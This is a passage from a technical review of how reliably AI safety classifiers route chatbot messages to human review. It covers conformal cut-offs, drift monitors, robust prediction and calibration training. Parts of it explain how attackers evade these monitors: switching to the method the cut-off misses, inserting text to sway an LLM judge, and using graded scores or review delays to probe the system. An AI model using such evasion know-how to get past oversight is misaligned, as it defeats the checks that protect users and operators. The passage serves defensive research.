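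The argument is mathematically correct, but it applies to attackers who don't learn from one conversation to the next. The operator calculates the cut-off from calibration conversations, in which attackers face a chatbot without it. After launch, even the same people would see which conversations end early and start new ones that avoid whatever ended the last one. They might also share what worked.

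Suppose the calibration pool contains equal numbers of attacks from ten methods. The cut-off stops every attack from nine of them and half the attacks from the tenth, so 5% of attacks succeed. If attackers notice and start using the tenth method for half of all attacks, the success rate rises to 25%, even though the guard and the cut-off haven't changed. If they use only the tenth method, it rises to 50%.

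The researchers checked unfamiliar attacks by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on three others. The guarantee held for most guards but failed for some, including Prompt Guard 2. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose the three strategies in advance rather than selecting ones that beat the system. They list new jailbreak methods as a limitation and suggest weighting the calibration data, but weighting can't help if the data contain nothing like the new attack.

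An operator can at least check whether the pool has changed. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare the chatbot's internal activity on incoming attack prompts with its activity on each known attack method. For every prompt and every known method, they compute a conformal p-value, which is low if the prompt is unusual for that method. Their monitor, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each method and takes the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method. It raises an alarm if that lowest average exceeds a set limit three times in a row.

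After attackers switch methods, the monitor needs 12 new prompts before the old ones stop affecting it. It detected 45.8% of unseen methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either monitor to Prompt Guard 2 or MTK escalated another 7% to 10% of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. However, the monitors track a stream of attack prompts. In live traffic, an operator would first have to separate these from harmless prompts, which is hardest for attacks that the classifier confidently labels harmless.

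### Cut-offs that keep learning

An operator can keep adjusting the cut-off instead of assuming a fixed pool. Adaptive conformal inference (Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès) uses feedback after each decision on whether the prediction set contained the correct label. With a 95% target, the cut-off moves 19 small steps toward caution after each error and one step back after each success. These steps balance only if about one set in 20 is wrong, so the long-run error rate approaches 5% whatever messages arrive. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), Bastani, Gupta and colleagues aim for a stronger result, with the target coverage holding even among predictions that used the same cut-off.

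Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct label after every decision, but reviewers label only the messages in the band. An operator who treated every unreviewed decision as correct would keep making the system less cautious while attacks got through.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents OCPQ, a method designed for this situation. For each message, the system either makes a prediction or gets the correct label, never both. It chooses which messages to label at random, regardless of score, so a message scored near 0 is as likely to get a label as any other, as in a random audit. Each label shows how every possible cut-off would have done on that message, and the system becomes more likely to use cut-offs that have done well.

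Over T messages, the method asks for about T^(2/3) labels. With M possible cut-offs and a setting β between 0 and 1,

expected label coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

With a million messages and 32 cut-offs, the method needs about 10,000 labels and loses at most 4.7 percentage points. With 6,404 messages, it needs labels for about 5.4% of them and can lose up to 25 points.

The researchers tested this on WildGuardMix, training DistilBERT to label plain prompts as "safe" or one of 13 kinds of risk. On adversarial rewrites, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed minimum, but the prediction sets grew. With β at 0.75 and 64 cut-offs, coverage was 72.1% and the average set contained 3 of the 14 labels. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given every label, produced somewhat smaller sets at the same coverage.

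Saturation would also cause trouble for OCPQ, which includes every label whose probability is within a distance m of the highest. If a two-label guard is more than 98.4% confident, its two probabilities differ by more than 0.968. Of 32 evenly spaced values of m from 0 to 1, only m = 1 would then include both labels, and it would do so for every message. An operator would have to space the values of m by log-odds instead.

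The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm but must choose all the messages in advance. Skalse and colleagues leave attackers who react to the system's decisions for future work, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who rewords a message after each refusal.

### Guarantees against small changes

Adversarially robust conformal prediction assumes that the attacker starts with an ordinary input and can change it only by a limited amount. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary conformal prediction against such changes. Their image classifier's prediction sets were supposed to contain the correct label 90% of the time, but they contained it only about 30% of the time on images with changes too small for people to notice.

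The fix is to make the nonconformity score change slowly. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, averages the scores S of the copies, and applies Φ^−1, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

smoothed score = Φ^−1(average of S(x + noise))

If the attacker moves the input by at most δ, the smoothed score rises by at most δ/σ. The operator therefore calibrates on clean inputs as usual and adds δ/σ to the cut-off.

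Suppose a two-label guard has a cut-off of 0.70 on its averaged scores, which gives a review band from 0.30 to 0.70. On the Φ^−1 scale, the cut-off is Φ^−1(0.70) = 0.52. Adding δ/σ = 0.5 raises it to 1.02, which converts back to a score of 0.85, so the review band widens to 0.15–0.85.

The average comes from a limited number of noisy copies, and Gendler and colleagues left the resulting error out of their guarantee. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version often gives trivial prediction sets, which contain every label. A two-label guard would then send everything to review. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy, but its guarantee still covers only attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input.

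That assumption doesn't suit text well. A change of 0.1 in the brightness of a pixel is well defined, but there is no word a tenth of the way from "bake" to "steal". *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) handles data made of zeros and ones with noise that flips values at random, so a small change means a few flips. In text, though, a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still ask for the same thing, while changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. A limit large enough to include every paraphrase would also include many messages with other meanings, and the guard would have to send nearly all of them to review. Turning the text into a list of numbers first doesn't solve this, because the numbers for an attacker's paraphrase can still be far from those for the original.

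### Blind spots across companies

All four detectors Biswas tested did worst, or tied for worst, on hijacks, even though the detectors come from three companies. According to Biswas, the classifiers fail because they rely on harmful wording, which hijacks don't contain.

The published miss rates limit what an ensemble could do. ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard each missed 104 of the 150 hijacks at their old cut-offs, so at least 58 hijacks got past both. With the new cut-offs they missed 149 and 144, so they could have disagreed on at most 7. Reviewers who read only the disagreements would have missed at least 143 hijacks.

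Using different kinds of detectors may help more than using different vendors. In another test, Biswas added text to the attacks to persuade the judge to approve them. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, but ProtectAI's fell from 68.1% to 18.6% and the larger Prompt Guard's from 55.7% to 4.3%, because they flagged the added text. An operator who reviewed disagreements between the detectors would have caught many of the attacks aimed at the judge. But an attacker who knew about all three detectors would leave that text out and look for messages that all three score as safe.

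## Can a classifier be trained to keep a middle band?

Training can partly preserve a middle band. A developer can train a guard to give contested messages intermediate scores, most directly by using the share of annotators who called each message unsafe as the label. Other training methods improve calibration or keep the size of the review queue steadier. There is less evidence that they move a guard's mistakes into the middle band, and very little that they work against attackers.

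### Holding back every score alike

Label smoothing makes every training label slightly uncertain. With K possible labels and a setting α between 0 and 1,

target = (1 − α) × label + α/K

where "label" is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. In a two-label guard with α = 0.1, the target for an unsafe message is 0.95 instead of 1. Cross-entropy is then lowest at log-odds of 2.9, so the log-odds no longer grow without limit.

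Focal loss keeps the original label and multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks as the guard becomes more confident in it. If q is the probability of the correct label,

loss = −(1 − q)^γ × ln q

With γ = 2, the factor is 0.0001 when q is 0.99, so training barely raises a score that is already that high. But the loss keeps falling until q reaches 1, so focal loss slows the growth of the log-odds without stopping it.

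Neither formula takes account of how doubtful a message is. Here are the targets for three messages on which annotators disagree to different degrees:

| Annotators who say "unsafe" | Majority vote | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A guard that learned the smoothed labels perfectly would score all three messages 0.95. The scores would look less extreme, but a reviewer still couldn't tell which message people disagreed about.

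Label smoothing can make confidence a worse guide to mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that differed only in the amount of smoothing. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy slightly, but more smoothing made the classifiers worse at ranking their mistakes below their correct decisions. On ImageNet, a classifier trained on smoothed labels could decide almost no images on its own if its error rate had to stay within 1%.

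Their explanation is easiest to follow with two labels, where π is the true probability that a message is unsafe. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds α(π − 0.5) to the average slope of the loss. When the guard says "unsafe", smoothing pushes the log-odds of "unsafe" down if the guard is right and π is close to 1, and up if it is wrong and π is close to 0. In the wrong case, ordinary training still pushes the log-odds down harder than smoothing pushes them up, but smoothing narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong decisions.

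Xia and colleagues repaired most of the damage after training by normalising each image's logits. That probably won't help a two-label guard, because if its two logits are centred on zero, dividing them by their overall size gives every message the same confidence.

### Training on how people voted

Soft labels based on the share of annotators who chose each label carry the missing information. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on them naturally improves calibration.

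*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a Polish safety classifier now in public use. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, and each text received seven or eight ratings on average. The classifier scores five categories separately, including hate and self-harm.

On 4,590 texts outside the training set, the larger of two models had a root-mean-square error of 0.122. Many of the shares must have been close to 0 and easy to match, which would lower the error, because more than half the texts were safe and most of the others probably belonged to one category. The shares are also rough, since seven or eight ratings give a standard error of about 0.18 when people are evenly split. A better test would train the same model on majority votes and compare how the two versions score the contested texts.

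Standard accuracy measures can penalise a classifier for learning the share of raters who consider a text hateful. Wróbel and colleagues labelled a text hateful if at least 60% of raters said it was, but treated any classifier score above 0.5 as a flag. A classifier that reproduced the shares exactly would therefore raise a "false alarm" on every text with a share between 50% and 60%.

The share of annotators who call a message unsafe measures disagreement among people, not the guard's own chance of being wrong. If every annotator would call a disguised request unsafe, its training target is 1, but a guard that misses the disguise may still score it near 0. Soft labels should bring contested messages into the review band, but they don't particularly help with clear-cut harm that the guard fails to detect.

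### Asking which label explains the text

LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, is a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. It judges a prompt as follows:

1. Show the model the label "unsafe" and the prompt with 15% of its tokens hidden.
2. Compute the log-probability of the hidden tokens and scale it up to the length of the whole prompt.
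3. Repeat with other random selections, three in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the label "safe", and subtract.

The result estimates

log-odds = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

By Bayes' rule, this difference equals the log-odds of "unsafe" if safe and unsafe messages are equally common. For a chatbot's response, the model takes the whole prompt as input and fills in only the response.

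This design may saturate less because the score depends on the whole text. Innocent words elsewhere in the sentence can make the score less extreme, even when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appears. Part of the training loss rewards the model for reconstructing the text well under its correct label, which discourages it from learning only a few telltale phrases.

But a classifier with this design can still saturate. The other part of the loss is still cross-entropy on the final score, and evidence adds up across the tokens of a prompt. Suppose each token's log-probability is 0.05 higher under "unsafe" than under "safe". A prompt of 20 tokens then has log-odds of 1 and a score of 0.73, while a prompt of 200 tokens has log-odds of 10 and a score of 0.99995.

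It's also unclear how much of the better calibration comes from reconstruction. The same trained model's average F1 was about four points lower when it predicted the label directly, but the researchers had trained it to reconstruct text, which put direct prediction at a disadvantage. The comparison also covers only F1 and ranking, not calibration. Averaging over several random selections lowered the calibration error too, so some of the benefit may come from using a small ensemble. With the default settings, each message takes six passes instead of one.

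The method seems to reduce one kind of mistake that rescaling can't fix, which is flagging a safe response because its prompt is unsafe. When the same 250 safe responses were paired with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 21 for Llama Guard 3, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. However, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard had almost no increase because they use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which is a much simpler fix.

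### Steadier queues on new formats

Pham and colleagues trained a small guard, UniGuard, to handle the same harm in different formats. They took 1,000 cases and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and as logs of AI agents using tools. Their loss compares the guard's confidence c on one version of a case with r, the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions:

loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

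The asymmetric loss penalizes overconfidence twice as much as underconfidence. For example, the penalty is 0.012 when c is 0.99 and r is 0.70, but 0.006 when the two values are swapped.

The formula can fail to penalize a confident mistake, because c is the guard's confidence in whichever label it chose, while r refers to the correct label. If the guard is 99% confident in the wrong label on one version but gives the correct label 95% on the others, c and r differ by only 0.04 and the penalty is zero. Only the ordinary classification loss, which UniGuard's training also includes, penalizes that mistake.

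The researchers then tested whether a review cut-off would still work on unfamiliar formats. They chose the cut-off on development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself, and applied it to three benchmarks. ATBench contains agent logs in a new format, and the other two require the guard to apply a policy supplied with each case.

| Benchmark | Sent to review without the loss | Sent to review with the loss | F1 on the rest without the loss | F1 on the rest with the loss |
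|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 66% | 27% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 58% | 22% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 59% | 24% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

Without the calibration loss, an operator who planned to review at most 20% of cases would have had to review about 60%. With the loss, the queue stayed close to its planned size. The overconfident guard's cut-off may have been so close to 1 that a small drop in confidence on new formats sent most cases to review.

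The results don't show that the loss puts more of the mistakes in the review queue. The version without it did better on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer, so a fair comparison would have both versions send the same share of cases to review. On PolicyGuardBench, sending 22% of cases to review raised F1 only from 64.8 to 67.2, so the queue there probably didn't catch many more mistakes than a random sample would have.

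Most of the improvement in calibration may be possible without training the guard differently. The loss reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) on the three benchmarks from 30.0% to 7.9%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18.5%, and Thermometer, which trains a separate model to predict a suitable temperature, reduced it to 10.2%. An operator could use Thermometer with a guard built by someone else.

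### Severity and uncertainty

Some guards give a level of risk instead of a probability that a message is unsafe. This can fill the middle of the scale, but possibly with moderately harmful messages rather than doubtful ones. Severity is how much harm a message could do, and uncertainty is how likely the guard is to be wrong about it. An insult can be classified as mild with certainty, while a chemistry question may have a small chance of being a request for help with a weapon.

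A review queue may need both the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a review costs $0.50 and reviewers are always right. If missing an insult costs $5, reviewing a possible insult is cheaper than allowing it when the chance of harm is above 10%. If missing a weapons request costs $5,000, the cut-off is 0.01%. So the review band for the gravest harms should extend almost to 0. A single risk score can't set both cut-offs, because a definite insult and an unlikely weapons request may have the same expected cost.

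*FlexGuard* (2026) is mainly about severity. Its guard reasons through a rubric and gives a score, such as 94 for violent content with usable details, so operators with stricter or looser policies can choose different cut-offs. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label also helps operators adjust strictness, although its developers derived it from disagreement between models.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses five ordered levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", for images, requests about images, and chatbots' responses. For requests and responses, the levels come from the verdicts of three classifiers, Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. Their labels can combine in twelve ways, which the researchers grouped into levels by how often items with each combination were unsafe in two existing datasets. For requests, the unsafe shares at the five levels were 2.7%, 21.1%,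 55.8%, 84.7% and 96.5%.

These levels mostly measure uncertainty, although the paper calls the resulting score a measure of risk severity. A mildly insulting request is labeled "unsafe core" if all three guards flag it, while a possible weapons request is placed in the middle if they disagree. A classifier trained on these labels also learns the guards' shared mistakes, as in distillation from an ensemble.

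The model trained on these labels turns each item into one number r and compares it with four learned cut-offs β₁ to β₄:

P(level above k) = σ(r − β_k)

It then converts the average level into a score from 0 to 100. The training targets give some probability to neighbouring levels, which discourages overconfidence. But two items with the same r have the same probabilities for all five levels, so the score can't record severity and uncertainty separately.

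The 8-billion-parameter version chose the exact level for 71.5% of 5,000 test items and came within one level for 96.6%. Always choosing the middle level would come within one level for 60%. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so these figures partly measure how well the model imitates other models. On 600 items labelled by people, it chose the exact level for 59.8% and came within one level for 91.7%. The original labels, which the model had learned from, agreed with people less often, at 52.5% and 83.8%.

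In another test, people compared 600 pairs of items and said which was riskier or called it a tie:

| Difference between the model's scores | People agreed with the order | People chose the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 2.7% |

An operator could move a cut-off by two points to change the size of the queue, but the added items wouldn't reliably be riskier than those left out. Differences of 15 points or more are much more meaningful.

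The model also has outputs that predict the verdict of each of the three original guards, and these predictions match the real verdicts 81% to 90% of the time. An operator could use them to estimate how much the guards disagree without running all three.

### Equal scores for equal meanings

A guard can also be trained to give the same score to different wordings of the same text. *Guarding the Meaning* does this without human safety labels. A language model paraphrases a chatbot's response, the guard scores every version, and training moves the scores towards a common target.

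With the mean or median as the training target, the guards became less accurate on BeaverTails. The method instead chooses a target based on how the paraphrases' log-odds of "safe" are distributed. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is less safe. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th. This raised accuracy by two to three points on average. But if the guard recognizes a harm in only one paraphrase, the 75th-percentile rule trains it to ignore that harm.

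Unlike cross-entropy, this loss gives the guard no reason to move beyond the scores it already gives, which may explain why it reduced overconfidence in some models. The table shows ECE on BeaverTails:

| Guard | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% |
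| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% |

The paper claims a reduction of up to 40%, but the largest in its table is 35%. The Granite models were fairly well calibrated before training, and training made them underconfident. Their best temperatures afterwards were 0.75 and 0.57, so correcting their scores meant making them more extreme.

Llama Guard 3 8B was better calibrated with both the training and temperature scaling (11.8% ECE) than with scaling alone (17.4%) or the training alone (18.2%). Unlike temperature scaling, the training can change verdicts and the ranking of messages.

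Training improved consistency less reliably in unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among responses that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently called safe, the share with at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0% after training. For the larger Granite model, it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Both models became more consistent on responses they had confidently called unsafe.

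### Whether the gains survive an attack

Automatic changes to the text can cause many misses, even when they don't target the classifier's weaknesses as an attacker's would. When Wróbel and colleagues altered capital letters, spacing, Polish accents and individual characters, the larger model's recall fell from 83.5% to 68.6%, while its false-alarm rate barely changed.

Most of the other tests also don't include an attacker who adapts. *Guarding the Meaning* deals with natural variation in wording and leaves adversarial training for future work. *Safety Reconstructed* warns that its results don't guarantee robustness to adaptive jailbreaks. Pham and colleagues tested new formats and policies, but don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues did include jailbreak instructions when generating their training data, but three existing guards supplied the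 labels, so any jailbreak that all three missed would have been labeled safe.

A graded score could help an attacker who can see it. With a saturated guard, ten rewordings of a harmful request may all score 1.000, so the attacker can't tell which came closest to passing. If the guard scores them between 0.70 and 0.95 instead, the attacker can see which changes help. *Safety Reconstructed* acknowledges that more informative scores could help people probe a moderation system, and LLaDA-Guard can also identify the words that raise a score the most. Operators can hide the scores from users, but an attacker may still infer from a review delay that a message landed in the middle band.

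A direct test would train two guards from the same model, one on majority votes and one with a method meant to preserve the middle band. Attackers would get the same number of attempts against each, and both guards would send the same share of ordinary traffic to review. The test would compare how many harmful messages score below each guard's lower cut-off and get through without review.
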